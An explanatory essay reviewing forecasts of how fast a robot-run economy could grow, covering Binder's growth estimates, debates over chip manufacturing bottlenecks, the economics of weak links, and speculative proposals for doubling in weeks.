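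Factories designed around human workers are a poor fit for an economy of robots. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. It considers four changes:

- **Fewer things for people.** Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments.
- **Better-run plants.** AI closes about a third of the productivity gap between plants, the share that the four factors studied by Bloom and colleagues could account for.
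- **Cheaper, less durable equipment.** A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, since nearly all its work would come when it was a tiny part of the total stock.
- **More labour and less machinery.** Once robots make labour cheap, a steel mill with more workers and fewer machines can be the better choice.

For the fourth change, Binder also looked at American input-output tables going back to 1947. The maximum growth rate has more than halved since then, because companies kept replacing workers with equipment. Letting each industry choose the best method from any period raises the rate again.

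Binder's central estimate, with these changes combined, is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Eight months is much better supported than four, because removing what only people need, together with shorter delays, already gives a rate of 0.88, and Binder considers this the most certain of the changes. The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become came from Anthropic's AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Nobody has tried running a 1947 steel mill with robots, and the link between management and productivity is only partly causal.

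### Could a better planner beat the human records?

Binder's shortest delays may still be too long, because they are based on human records that a better planner could beat. Such a planner could order equipment with long delivery times before the design was complete, avoid expensive mistakes or choose a design that needs fewer scarce parts. The Manhattan Project would have had its uranium sooner if its leaders had thought earlier of running their plants in sequence.

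But the record construction times may also be too short to apply to a whole economy, because thousands of projects could not all have the best site, the first place in the queue and equipment that somebody else had already made. Ordering early would help all of them only if suppliers had the capacity to fill the orders.

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* makes the optimistic case that economics sets no theoretical limit on how productive new equipment could be. It accepts that expanding the stock of equipment tenfold in ten years would be far too expensive with today's technology. Better machines could change that, but today's machines would have to make the first of them.

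### The argument over chips

Robots also need chips, which take unusually long to produce. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that making more chips probably has the longest delay of the ways AI could speed up its own progress. A commenter on Binder's first post asked whether doubling leading-edge chip output every year would be the main obstacle to fast growth.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chip factories (fabs) would be only a small part of the equipment in an economy arranged for growth. Such an economy could make up for their long construction times by building more of them. For example, at a growth rate of 0.7 per year, it would become almost five times as large in the 27 months that TSMC's Tainan fab took to build (e^(0.7 × 2.25) ≈ 4.8), so builders would have to start enough fabs for that larger economy now. If fabs would otherwise take 1 percent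 of investment, they would take about 5 percent, which is affordable.

The commenter answered that it depends on whether huge spending can expand such a complex industry, and that the shortage might come only after several doublings. Binder conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck within a larger industry group.

How fast production could grow depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's central figure is 1 petaflop per second (a thousand trillion calculations per second), one estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that, so 100 million robots would need about 27 million chips. If a wafer yields 53 good chips, as a mature process might, that is about 500,000 wafers. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month could make them in five months, not counting memory chips or the chips needed for other uses of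 AI.

If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing power, which is within the very wide range of estimates, supplying the same robots within a year would take about 40 such fabs. ASML's lithography machines from 2025 would equip fewer than two of them. Chip supply would then limit robot production for years, unless robots could use older chips or AI became more efficient.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, is much more pessimistic. The engineer estimates that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, leading-edge chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14 percent now. AI would analyse defects faster, but fabs would still have to wait for lithography machines, test wafers and equipment trials. Humanoid robots would add little because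 fabs are already highly automated.

The engineer calls these figures a guess based on experience. They are believable for two or three years, since most fabs that will open in that time are already under construction. They are little help in predicting the following decade, when new suppliers could be making lithography machines. The article also assumes that concrete's curing time is fixed, although builders can shorten it with steam or special cements.

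In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip production up to 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. The Samsung engineer disagrees, arguing that companies can train technicians quickly. TSMC's delays in Arizona support Negele and colleagues' view, at least for installing machines. AI could do the work of many of the missing engineers, but installing machines also requires skilled manual work.

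### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think that automation will speed up economic growth only slowly, because production has "weak links". If many tasks are necessary and can't easily replace one another, the slowest task limits total output. For example, if robots build transformers but only people can test them, the number of testers limits how many transformers the factory can ship.

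Binder replies that people would move to the tasks AI could not yet do. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold, or double 4.3 times, before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. If people had to do one task in five, production could double only 2.3 times before labour ran short.

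The reply assumes that any worker can learn any remaining task. In 1950 the toolmaker Warner & Swasey found it hard to train even 1,000 recruits at once. The first robots will also come from factories that rely on manual labor, and Binder himself expects that factories might employ more people during the early boom.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti consider the whole economy, including services that people may always prefer to get from other people. Binder counts physical output, and a shortage of workers in those services would not stop robots from building steel mills. Total income could therefore grow slowly for a while even as industrial output doubled every year or two.

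Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A forum post that shared it objected that Binder's work shows that fast growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's answer, which is mostly political, is that a country that allowed automated factories would soon be vastly richer and better armed than its rivals, so some country would allow them. That is a reason to expect governments to permit the buildup, but suppliers may still hesitate to expand, as the American toolmakers did in 1940.

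### Doubling in weeks

The fastest proposals would replace most of today's equipment. Another commenter on Binder's series argued that many industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. The shop would later build larger machines. The commenter acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. Smaller parts also need finer tolerances, which could make the machines harder to build.

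Forethought uses the reproduction of living things to estimate an upper limit on growth. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. A comment on a LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* goes further, proposing to breed masses of small organisms that would merge into large biological robots and build ordinary factories. Flies and rats show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show that an industrial economy can, because they eat food that other organisms have made and can't make steel or chips.

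Binder's own proposal for faster growth covers only energy. He describes solar panels made of thin plastic film that would last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it. After adding the factories and the time needed to build them, he finds that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. Other industries, such as chipmaking, might not grow as fast.

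The panels rely on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. AI might find a reliable way to predict its lifetime. Otherwise, a full test would take a year, long enough for the planned energy system to double at least twelve times.
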